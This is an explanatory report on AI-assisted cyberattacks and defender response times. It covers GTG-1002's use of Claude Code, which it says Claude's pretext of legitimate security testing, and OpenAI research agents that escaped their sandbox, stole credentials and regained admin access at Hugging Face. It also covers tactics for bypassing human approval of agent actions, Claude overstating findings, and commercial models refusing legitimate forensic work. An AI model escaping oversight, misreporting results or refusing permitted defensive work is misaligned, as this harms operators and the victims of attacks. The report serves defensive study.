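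Breakout time doesn't measure the speed of thefts that don't require moving to another machine. CrowdStrike describes a group that tricks employees over the phone into giving up their logins. In one case, the group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The account already gave it access to the company's online applications.

Time to data theft is the time between an intruder first gaining access and starting to copy data out. The longest series of measurements comes from Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Its *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (2025) reports that the average fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2024.

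For newer attacks, Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) gives 72 minutes in the fastest cases. According to SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate*, this figure covers the fastest quarter of intrusions, which had taken 285 minutes a year earlier. The sample contains more than 750 major incidents in over 50 countries that Unit 42 handled between October 2024 and September 2025, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026).

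The fourfold gain in speed may come from a small change in the mix of cases. In 2024, one in five intruders already began stealing data in under an hour. If 285 and 72 minutes are the times by which a quarter of intruders had begun, and the 2024 figures describe the same set of cases, then the share who began within 72 minutes was already between 20 and 25 percent in 2024 and rose to 25 percent. The figures do not show whether the slower three quarters sped up.

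| Interval | Publisher | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First access to lateral movement, average | CrowdStrike | About 48 minutes (2024) | 29 minutes (2025) | Criminal intrusions |
| First access to data theft, average | Palo Alto Networks | 9 days (2021) | 2 days (2024) | Unit 42's incidents |
| First access to data theft, fastest quarter | Palo Alto Networks | 285 minutes (a year earlier) | 72 minutes (to September 2025) | More than 750 major incidents |
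| First access to hand-off between groups, median | Kutscher | More than 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds (2025) | Mandiant's investigations that involved a hand-off |

In Mandiant's investigations, the median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in a network before anyone detects it, rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Kutscher attributes the rise to attackers' growing skill at evading defences. A 27-second breakout is of little use to attackers who want long-term access, such as spies who plan to read a ministry's email for a year.

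### The ransomware attack of under ten hours

In September 2026, Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* described an attacker who used AI agents to break into a company and seek a ransom. The attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions, and the agents did the rest in under ten hours. They used more than 50 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and needed no zero-day vulnerabilities.

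The attacker entered through an interface that the company had exposed to the internet, and an agent mapped the internal services behind it. Sub-agents then searched the company's code for passwords and access tokens. Some of the tokens opened the system that stored the company's other secrets, including its main administrative credentials. The attacker also misused the company's automated process for building software to steal keys to its cloud accounts, then used those keys to run further work on the company's own AI service at the company's expense.

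One step failed because a rule against unapproved changes stopped the attacker from planting backdoors in the files that configure the company's cloud systems.

Unit 42 compares the attack to the work of several red teams, groups that companies hire to test their defences by attacking them, and estimates that people would have needed about two weeks. That is about 34 times as long as the attack counting nights and weekends (336 hours), or eight times as long counting only ten eight-hour working days (80 hours). No human team attacked the same network for comparison.

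The attacker said during the ransom negotiations that agents did the work, but might have exaggerated to frighten the victim. Unit 42 also found traces of a multi-agent system. The attacker's software called several AI models in parallel, and agents used structured text files as shared state to pass information to one another and to later sessions. Investigators judged with high confidence that AI had written the scripts that managed the operation. These traces make heavy use of AI very likely, but they do not show how much time it saved.

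### GTG-1002 and the claim of 80 to 90 percent

The hackers that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 left a fuller record, because Anthropic could see how they used its model. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

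The hackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it through MCP to ordinary security-testing tools. Claude acted as the orchestrator and gave sub-agents separate tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password. The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude agents did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval at three main points: before the agents exploited a flaw, used stolen credentials to move through a network, or took data out. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and using it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person's part took five to twenty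 minutes.

Anthropic based its estimate of the AI's share of the work on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At its peak, the framework made several requests per second. A conventional scanning program can do that too, so the rate alone does not prove that a model was making decisions. Anthropic has stronger evidence in its data on the hackers' use of Claude, which includes signs that the model was analysing stolen data. Even so, the AI's share of the work does not show how much it influenced the outcome, because an operator who spends ten minutes choosing which government agency to break into may have more effect than hours of scanning.

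The GTG-1002 campaign is better evidence of saved labour than of record speed. Anthropic gives times for individual phases but no total for a complete intrusion, and some operations ran over several days. Guru, Moix and Klein later counted 30 ATT&CK techniques in the campaign in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Dozens of medium-risk attackers in their sample used a similar number. They found that GTG-1002 stood out because its agent chained the techniques together and chose many of the next steps itself.

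Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check every result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks with the models of 2025.

### Administrative access in eight minutes

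The security company Sysdig recorded a faster attack on 28 November 2025. Brucato and Clark (2026) reconstructed it from the victim's cloud logs in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. The attacker found a working login in storage that the victim had left public. Within six minutes, the attacker had surveyed the account and taken on several existing roles. At eight minutes, the attacker replaced the code of a small program that ran with administrative rights so that it issued new keys for an administrator's account. By minute 11, the attacker had created another administrator.

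This route to administrative access was already documented. The attacker still had to change the program three times because the first target, an account with "admin" in its name, had no administrative rights.

The rest of the attack was slower. The published timeline lists no events between minutes 11 and 58. The attacker then used the victim's AI models, collected data and tried to rent powerful computers at the victim's expense. The attacker lost access after 1 hour and 51 minutes.

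Brucato and Clark infer that the attacker used AI from several clues. The attacker very quickly produced code with thorough comments and error handling. One session was named "claude-session". A script referred to an online code repository that does not exist, and the attacker tried to access accounts with made-up numbers, such as 123456789012. Such invented details are typical of language models, although a person could have copied the account number from sample code. The clues make AI assistance likely, but they don't establish whether an agent chose the steps or a person pasted in code from a chatbot.

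Sysdig later reported a clearer case. *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own* (Alger, 2026) describes an intrusion in which, according to the researchers, an agent took less than an hour to carry out everything after the initial break-in.

### How much of the speed is due to AI?

Automated attacks were fast long before language models. In January 2003, the Slammer worm doubled the number of infected computers about every 8.5 seconds during its first minute. Each copy sent itself to random internet addresses. But Slammer could exploit only one flaw, and Microsoft had released a patch for it six months earlier. An AI agent takes far longer over each step, but it can read what it finds on an unfamiliar network and change its next step accordingly.

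Human-run intrusions were speeding up before AI agents could run much of an attack. The average time to data theft fell from nine days in 2021 to two in 2024. Anthropic believes GTG-1002, detected in September 2025, was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run mostly without human intervention. Unit 42's sample for the 72-minute figure ended that month, so agents that run whole attacks can explain little of the fall from 285 minutes. Simpler uses of AI may explain more, since Palo Alto Networks reports that attackers used it for reconnaissance, phishing and writing scripts.

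CrowdStrike's August report similarly says that the time to exploit was already shrinking before the most advanced AI models were widely used to find flaws. The company expects those models to shorten that time further. Two of three recent Linux flaws with reliable attack code, including CopyFail, were reportedly found through research that used AI. Such research could speed up even attackers who never use AI, because they can copy the published code.

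The steepest fall in the published figures has a cause unrelated to AI. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in, then pass their access to another group, which may deploy ransomware. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that only 9 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved a hand-off. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year that breaches directly resulted from AI, and that most successful intrusions still stemmed from human and organisational failures.

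Data on how criminals use AI also suggest that it had a limited effect on breakout time in 2025. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, used Claude for lateral movement, the step at which breakout time ends, while 69 percent used it to develop tools such as malware. A better tool prepared in advance can still shorten a breakout, and some of these people may have used another company's model once inside a network. The sample also includes only accounts with enough detail to classify. Over the year, use shifted somewhat towards work inside networks the attackers had already entered.

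In 2025, Unit 42 ran the best-known test of AI's effect on attack speed, simulating a ransomware attack with AI at every stage and reaching data theft in 25 minutes. Palo Alto Networks called this a hundredfold increase in speed. The claim appears to compare the simulation with the average real incident of 2024, which took two days, or about 115 times as long. But real intruders also sleep, wait for buyers and work on several victims at once, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI. A controlled test, in which the same team attacked the same network with and without AI, would be more informative than this comparison or any of the averages above.

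Most of the figures also come from companies that sell protection against fast attacks. These companies benefit from publicizing the fastest cases, and each mainly sees attacks on its own customers. Yet some of the most cautious assessments come from the same companies. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, from mid-2026, threat-intelligence director Andy Piazza said the team had seen no meaningful shift in attackers' capabilities. Piazza thought attackers were applying AI to methods they already used, and that the campaigns were at an early stage and had not had major effects. Piazza expected this to change as more attackers adopted AI.

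Unit 42's Richard Emerson agreed in the same article that AI had not created fundamentally new ways to break into systems, but was more worried about scale. Emerson pointed to a ransomware operation in which an agent worked through the whole attack, though not fully autonomously, and predicted that such systems would eventually outpace human defenders working alone.

The September ransomware case supports Piazza's point about methods, since every technique was known and an ordinary rule stopped one of the steps. It is harder to reconcile with the view that these campaigns had no major effects, because the attacker gained control of the company's main credentials. The case shows that a person with agents can now do serious damage within a day using old techniques, though a single case cannot show how common such attacks have become.

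### Faster steps, longer hours and cheap failures

An attack can finish sooner even if no step is faster. Suppose an intrusion takes 60 steps, and each needs 5 minutes for a tool to run and 25 minutes for a person to read the result and decide what to do next. That adds up to 30 hours of work. The table shows how long the attack would take under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Time from start to finish |
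|---|---|
| One person, eight hours a day | 78 hours |
| One agent as slow as the person, working without a break | 30 hours |
| Three such agents, if the work divides evenly | 10 hours |
| One agent that decides in 1 minute instead of 25 | 6 hours |

Three agents could therefore finish in ten hours without making any decision faster than a person. In practice, the work would not divide evenly, because some steps depend on earlier results. The total time of the attack that Unit 42 investigated does not show which of these advantages mattered most. Unit 42 reports that the attacking agents read tool output and moved quickly to the next step, but they also worked in parallel.

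Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks from December 2025 to August 2026 that show these advantages separately. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they are not typical. In the clearest example of speed, an attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Persistence mattered more than speed in a campaign by Chinese-speaking operators, two of them university students. Some of their agents searched for flaws in security products and collected documents while the operators were away. Saved notes let later sessions resume where earlier ones stopped. One continuous workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The benefit was a steady supply of new attacks, which measures of attack speed don't capture.

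Parallel work mainly increases the number of victims. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days by adapting one successful method to each. That averages a little over three hours per company, a pace one person could hardly have kept up around the clock. Similarly, GTG-1002's agents surveyed several organisations at once and kept separate records for each.

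Failure also becomes cheaper when a person does not have to spend an afternoon on every attempt. If a method has a 5 percent chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

*P* = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

Fifty independent attempts give a 92 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent, because a defence that stops one may stop the others. But an agent can change its method after each failure. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents rebuilt the malware and retested it until the product no longer detected it.

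## Why do human responders fall behind, and does automated defence close the gap?

Human responders fall behind because an intruder can do lasting harm in less time than people need to notice an alert, judge it and act. They also fall behind when they see a warning and do not act on it, which has little to do with the attacker's speed. Automated defence can remove some of the delay, but if software acts without human approval, nobody can catch its mistakes before it acts on them.

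### The condition for stopping an attack in time

Responding to an attack takes five steps. People or software have to detect suspicious activity, triage the alert (judge how serious it is), decide what to do, contain the intruder and recover the affected systems. Containment must finish before the harm becomes irreversible:

*t*(detect) + *t*(triage) + *t*(decide) + *t*(contain) < *t*(harm)

The left side adds up the time each step takes, starting from the intruder's first access. The right side is the time until the intruder does something the owner cannot undo. Recovery comes after containment, so it does not count towards the deadline.

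How quickly defenders must respond depends on what the attacker wants. An owner can change a stolen password or restore encrypted files from a backup, but cannot recall customer records that someone has copied. Suppose the online shop's software notices an intruder after 5 minutes. The alert waits 15 minutes for an analyst, who takes 10 minutes to decide what to do and 5 to disconnect the affected machine. Containment then takes 35 minutes, which is longer than the 29-minute average breakout time of 2025 but fast enough to stop an intruder who starts stealing data after 72 minutes. If software disconnected the machine without waiting for the analyst, containment would take 10 minutes, which is still too slow to stop a theft that takes five.

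Published averages are far longer. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives IBM's latest figures, a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. The 247-day total is slightly longer than the previous year's. Mandiant's median of 14 days to detection is much shorter, partly because a few intrusions that stay hidden for a very long time raise a mean but hardly affect a median. Neither figure shows how long triage and decisions take, and IBM's covers only breaches, leaving out attacks that defenders stopped early.

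In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI. At 22:43, according to noze, a stolen credential gave them administrative control of several clusters. Their last action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut their network access. Containment took about 46 hours from the first command, and the agents held the stolen credential for more than 39 of those hours.

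### How many analysts would the attack have needed?

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) counts 17,613 actions over about 108 hours, or roughly 163 an hour. The number of analysts who must be on duty at any moment is:

analysts = (actions per hour × share that raise an alert × minutes per alert) ÷ 60

The table assumes that each alert takes ten minutes.

| Assumption | Alerts per hour | Analysts on duty |
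|---|---|---|
| 1% of actions raise an alert | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 10% raise an alert | 16 | 2.7 |
| 10% raise an alert, busiest day | 32 | 5.3 |
| 10% of groups of related actions raise an alert | 5.8 | 1.0 |

At 1 percent, one analyst can easily keep up. At 10 percent, the company needs nearly three analysts on duty at all hours, which takes about eleven employees working 40 hours a week. A single analyst would clear only six of the 16 alerts arriving each hour. After 13 hours, about as long as the agents took to gain control of several clusters, the backlog would be 22 hours of work.

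The last row shows how software could reduce the workload just by grouping actions. Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 sets, and one alert per set would require one analyst instead of nearly three. That analyst would be busy almost all the time, so a burst of alerts would still create a queue.

These alert rates are assumptions. The real workload could have been lower, because some of the actions ran on a rented machine that Hugging Face could not see. It could also have been higher, because the same analysts also handle alerts from ordinary activity.

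### Warnings that people did not act on

More analysts would have made little difference if no alert reached them. Several of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals during the attack, but none led to an alert serious enough to call in the staff on duty. Accounts differ on why. According to noze, nobody had connected the signals while the attack was under way. Hatagale (2026), in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, writes that the software did connect them but failed to raise the alert's priority. If Hatagale is right, the detection software worked, but a faulty escalation rule wasted the time it had saved. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

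Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that, over several days, Hugging Face's defences had blocked numerous earlier attempts to make its servers send forbidden requests, and nobody reacted. Security software often logs blocked attempts as routine information, which makes them easy to dismiss. A low priority is reasonable for a single attempt, but an agent can keep trying until one works. Kaspersky recommends raising the priority automatically when the number of blocked attempts jumps.

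OpenAI had even more time. It received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but its responders let the ExploitGym test continue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes activity from 13 May, when agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found the evidence after the July attack and argues that noticing it in May could have prevented the break-in. That is plausible, but there is no evidence that the May probing breached Hugging Face's systems, and the files may have looked less alarming at the time.

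In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), security engineer Horatau calls the incident a major failure of security operations and regards the shared package store as an old mistake in sandbox design. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports the opposing view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI had weeks to stop the test, which supports Horatau's view on response time but does not show whether the same controls would hold against more capable agents.

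OpenAI's new procedure aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, which allows up to an hour before they are expected to pause the work. An hour would have been enough to act at Hugging Face before the agents obtained the cluster credential, but it is twice the average criminal breakout time. OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if the people it calls do not respond.

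### Does human approval keep agents under control?

Owners can also try to prevent harm by making their own agents wait for a person's approval before acting, so that nobody has to race to contain the result. This is known as having a human in the loop. Microsoft's red team spent a year attacking working agent systems and found that bypassing human approval was the failure it could exploit most consistently.

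One cause was consent fatigue, in which people who see many requests start to approve them without reading. Some systems let the model decide when to ask for approval, and the testers influenced that decision. They also broke harmful actions into steps that each seemed too minor to need review. In several tests, hostile text from outside led to serious results, such as data theft, with no human action beyond starting the agent. Microsoft describes the frequency as very high but gives no rate, and a red team looks for weak points on purpose. The finding is good evidence that approval is fragile, but it does not show how often criminals get round it.

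Approving every action tires reviewers because agents act so often. If an agent acted 163 times an hour, as the attackers did in July, and each decision took 20 seconds, a person would spend 54 minutes of every hour reviewing its actions. If only one action in twenty needed approval, reviewing would take under three minutes an hour.

Microsoft therefore advises owners to require more approval for actions that are hard to reverse or could cause widespread damage. Fixed rules should determine when the system asks for approval, so that a manipulated model cannot skip this step. The system should also split a combined request into its parts and describe each part to the owner based on the commands the agent is about to run, because the agent's description may be misleading. In the online shop, a request to "finish the library upgrade" might cover four routine edits and one command that sends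 customer records to an outside address. The owner would see that command listed separately, with a description of what it does.

Splitting approval requests also increases their number, which makes fatigue worse unless routine edits can go ahead without approval. Someone then has to decide in advance which edits are routine, and Microsoft's testers succeeded partly by combining routine steps to produce harmful results. Microsoft recommends watching for unusual numbers or patterns of approval requests, which could reveal an attempt to wear the owner down.

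### The slower pace of patching

Patching a flaw stops intruders from using it, but companies typically take weeks to do it. In Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier (SecurityWeek, 2026). Organisations patched only 26 percent of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38 percent. By comparison, most of the attacks CrowdStrike saw on flaws with public attack code came within two days of the code's release.

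The backlog grew because there was more to patch. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median organisation had 16 flaws from the government list to fix, up from 11. Multiplying each number by the share patched gives about four flaws in both years. The comparison is rough, because the two figures need not describe the same organisations, but it suggests that security teams fixed about as many flaws as before.

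Verizon's data run from November 2024 to October 2025 (CPO Magazine, 2026), so AI developments in 2026 cannot explain these results. If AI now helps researchers and attackers find more flaws, the same teams have more flaws to deal with and less time for each.

For example, on 19 July, agents on OpenAI's own systems noticed that the machine hosting their sandbox ran a version of Linux with a recently published flaw. They downloaded attack code, adapted it and took control of the machine. Patching the machine quickly would have closed that route, but it could not have closed the previously unknown flaws the agents had already used to reach the internet.

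### AI helped Hugging Face reconstruct the attack

Investigators have to learn what an intruder touched before they can be confident that a system is clean. At one minute per action, a person would need more than seven 40-hour weeks to read the July records. Hugging Face had AI agents analyse them and reports that this took hours instead of the usual days. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the stolen credentials, separated real damage from false leads and decoded data that the attackers had disguised. A plain text search had found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, according to noze.

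The speed is Hugging Face's own estimate, and nobody ran a manual investigation for comparison. The estimate is still credible, because software can easily divide the work of searching and sorting thousands of similar records. Deciding which records to believe was harder. Rob Lee writes in a commentary for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that the evidence included the agents' monologues and test code that looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies instead of trying to prove that each machine was safe.

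The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists replacing credentials in bulk and rebuilding machines among the measures that worked. Both reduce the need to reconstruct the attack perfectly, but they interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI's experience shows why credentials matter in recovery. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used it to create a new administrator login and regain control without breaking in again. OpenAI shut down the research model's family on 23 July, then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

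### Why did commercial models refuse to help?

Hugging Face first sent its attack records to leading commercial models, which noze names as Claude Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the records contained real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company.

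The refusals hampered the analysis of the attack but not its discovery, because Hugging Face's detection software had already flagged the intrusion. Still, a company that first learns of such a restriction during an incident loses time it urgently needs. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a model before an incident, and to make sure it is one they can run themselves. It says its experience is not an argument against safeguards. Lee adds that an arrangement to request an exception from a provider is no substitute for a tested model.

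The incident became part of a larger dispute over open models. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia cited it when announcing an alliance to give defenders open AI tools. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good, but he rejected the assumption that open access helps defenders more than attackers and argued that developers should test for the risk before release. The July case supports Nvidia's narrower point that defenders need a model that will do the work. It cannot show which side gains more, since criminals can download the same model and remove its safeguards.

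### When should software act without asking?

Automatic containment lets software disable an account, cancel a login or disconnect a machine as soon as it detects an attack. This removes the wait for an analyst, which took 25 of the 35 minutes in the shop example. But every false alarm now cuts off a legitimate user or machine.

False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when a detector is accurate. Suppose the shop's systems record 100,000 events a day, and ten of them belong to an attack. The detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless events. It will raise about 109 alarms a day, of which only nine, or about 8 percent, are correct.

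Whether the software should act on such an alarm depends on what the action costs. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is correct, *L* the loss that acting would prevent and *C* the cost of acting by mistake. Acting is worthwhile if:

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If *p* is 8 percent and a successful attack would cost the shop $50,000, the left side is $4,000. Suspending one account by mistake might cost $20, so the right side is about $18 and the software should act. Closing the whole shop by mistake might cost $10,000, which makes the right side $9,200, so the software should ask a person first. The calculation assumes that either action would stop the attack. It favours small, reversible steps that give a person time to investigate.

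An attacker can exploit an automated defence by deliberately setting off the alarms that trigger it. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows the usernames can lock people out without breaking in. In 2009, the Conficker worm guessed passwords on the networks it entered, and its wrong guesses locked employees out of their accounts. Frequent lockouts can also lead a system's owner to turn the protection off.

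Security software can cause wide damage without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike's software automatically downloaded a faulty update and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand. Any defence that can change every machine before a person has checked the first one carries the same danger, although this update was not a containment action.

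Survey evidence suggests that automation helps overall. IBM found that organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security identified and contained breaches about 65 days faster than those that used neither, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) also links extensive use to savings of $1.93 million per breach. But IBM sells such tools, and the companies that buy them may also have more staff and better procedures. The comparison also covers many uses of automation, so it does not show the effect of automatic containment alone. And because these breaches last months, a 65-day gain is weak evidence that automation helps against attacks that finish within an hour.

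### What the 2010 flash crash shows about automated systems

Two automated systems can each follow a sensible rule and still cause harm by reacting to each other. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. US regulators traced part of the fall to a program selling 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of the share market. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price.

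High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster, even though there were few lasting buyers. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Other buyers came in, and prices began to recover. Traders and researchers have disputed how much the selling program contributed, but the episode shows how a feedback loop can move too fast for people to supervise.

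A similar loop could develop in the online shop. A defence agent detects a burst of failed logins and disables the coding agent's account. Because the work has stopped, the planner starts new coding agents, which all try to log in. The defence agent treats these attempts as a larger attack and disables more accounts.

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops an automated process when it passes a set limit. The shop's owner might let the defence agent disable ten accounts in ten minutes before it has to call a person. Another limit could stop the planner from replacing agents that fail repeatedly. The 2010 trading pause worked partly because it applied to both buyers and sellers. A pause in a company's defences does not stop an intruder, who could trigger the breaker on purpose and continue the attack. The breaker should therefore leave existing blocks in place and stop only further drastic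 steps by the software.

Lee's commentary recommends authorising named people, before any incident occurs, to shut down an agent. Otherwise, finding someone senior enough to decide can take longer than the shutdown itself.

### Limits that work without a fast reaction

Owners can also make irreversible harm slower or impossible. Segmentation divides a network so that control of one part does not give access to the rest. Hatagale reports that the agents' damage stopped where Hugging Face's systems denied permissions by default, and that those rules blocked every real attempt to change its cloud systems. The agents advanced quickly where the divisions failed. The credential they stole on 11 July worked on several clusters because someone had misconfigured it.

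Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen login works. A token that expires after 15 minutes is useless to an intruder who finds it in a file the next day. But the agents at Hugging Face also stole a signing key, which let them issue valid new tokens at any time. Hatagale recommends keeping such keys in separate hardware that signs tokens without releasing the key.

A rate limit caps how much an account can do in a given time. If it caps the number of records an account can copy per hour, an intruder can take at most that number multiplied by the response time in hours through that account. With a limit of 500 records an hour, an intruder could take up to 23,000 records if the response took 46 hours, as Hugging Face's did, but no more than 500 if it came within an hour. The limit protects large collections better than small, valuable files. One of the private archives that the agents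 took from Hugging Face was only 16 megabytes, and Hatagale counts 56 of the roughly 17,600 actions as data theft.

Decoys address the problem of false alarms. Lee recommends planting fake credentials and systems, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake login, so its use is a much stronger sign of an attack than an unusual file or a failed request. A decoy is therefore a better trigger for automatic containment, provided the owner's own agents avoid it.

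All these limits need maintenance. Agents got past the new restrictions on OpenAI's rebuilt package store less than 47 hours after it came online. OpenAI now advises companies to set up several independent limits and to have their own AI agents continually attack those limits, because a routine change can reopen a path that was closed the week before.

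## Which threats does OWASP list for AI agents?

One of the best-known lists of threats to AI agents comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance for software developers. Its documents on agents include a catalogue of numbered threats, a guide to finding threats in multi-agent systems, and a short list called the Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

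### How OWASP makes its lists

Volunteers write these documents and a board of experts reviews them. OWASP (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the Top 10. The reviewers included staff from NIST (the US standards agency), the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon.

The contributors chose the entries by expert judgement rather than by counting incidents, so the list doesn't show how often each kind of attack happens. OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications draws partly on test results from real software. Expert judgement is a reasonable basis for a list in a new field, where waiting for statistics would take too long. But many of the contributors work for companies that sell protection for agents, so they have an interest in presenting the risks as serious.

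Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) argue in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the risks are not theoretical, and they name a specific case for six of the ten entries. At least one of the six, an attack on the early agent Auto-GPT, was a demonstration by the security company Positive Security. All six cases centred on a single agent or assistant. The entries on communication between agents and on cascading failures have no named case.

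### Three documents with different purposes

*Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* (February 2025), OWASP's reference catalogue, describes 15 threats, numbered T1 to T15, and ways to reduce them. *Agent Security*, a review of the catalogue, groups three of them as multi-agent threats: agent communication poisoning (T12), rogue agents (T13) and human attacks on multi-agent systems (T14).

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* followed in April 2025. It applies the catalogue to example systems and adds threats, numbered up to T47. A security team would use it to work out which threats apply to a system they are designing.

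OWASP published the Top 10 "for 2026" in December 2025. OWASP (2025) presents it as a starting point for people who build, defend or manage agents. Its entries have the prefix ASI, for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. Iternal's *CISO Field Guide* (2026) warns against merging the Top 10's numbering with the catalogue's. Memory poisoning, for example, is T1 in the catalogue and ASI06 in the Top 10.

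### The ten entries

The meanings in this table follow the summary by Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*.

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker uses text to turn an agent towards a different goal |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | An agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | An agent gains or passes on authority it should not have |
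| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The system loads a malicious or altered tool, model, prompt or outside agent |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | An agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker plants false information in what an agent remembers or retrieves |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents |
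| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and does more harm as it goes |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust an agent too much |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts harmfully |

Some drafts and early announcements call ASI01 "Agent Behavior Hijack" and ASI06 "Memory & Context Injection".

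Sotiropoulos also suggests which entries to prioritise in each kind of system. For an assistant built into office software, they are ASI01, ASI06 and ASI09. For a company's own multi-agent system, they are ASI03, ASI06, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI10. When agents from different organisations work together, ASI04 replaces ASI06, and the risk rises from high to critical. The other entries still matter. For example, the attack on the online shop began when a web page changed the planner's steps, which is a goal hijack (ASI01), and ASI01 is not among the priorities for multi-agent systems.

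### Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07)

Agents often exchange plans and results over an internal channel without checking who sent a message or whether anyone changed it on the way. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker copies a legitimate agent's description and uses it to register a fake agent. The other agents accept the fake agent and send it messages about their work, which the attacker can read or alter.

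An attacker can also record a genuine message and resend it later. Suppose the shop's planner gives the coding agent access to the checkout page on Monday and withdraws it on Tuesday. If the system does not check when a message was written, a copy of Monday's message could restore the access on Wednesday. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* lists this kind of replay among the common patterns, along with attacks that force agents back to an older, weaker version of a protocol. The entry also covers covert channels, such as signals that agents hide in the timing of their messages.

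The main defences are signed messages and mutual authentication, in which both agents prove their identity before they exchange anything. Aikido, a security company, adds protection against replay and a directory that verifies agents before listing them. A system can block replay by giving every message a number that it accepts only once.

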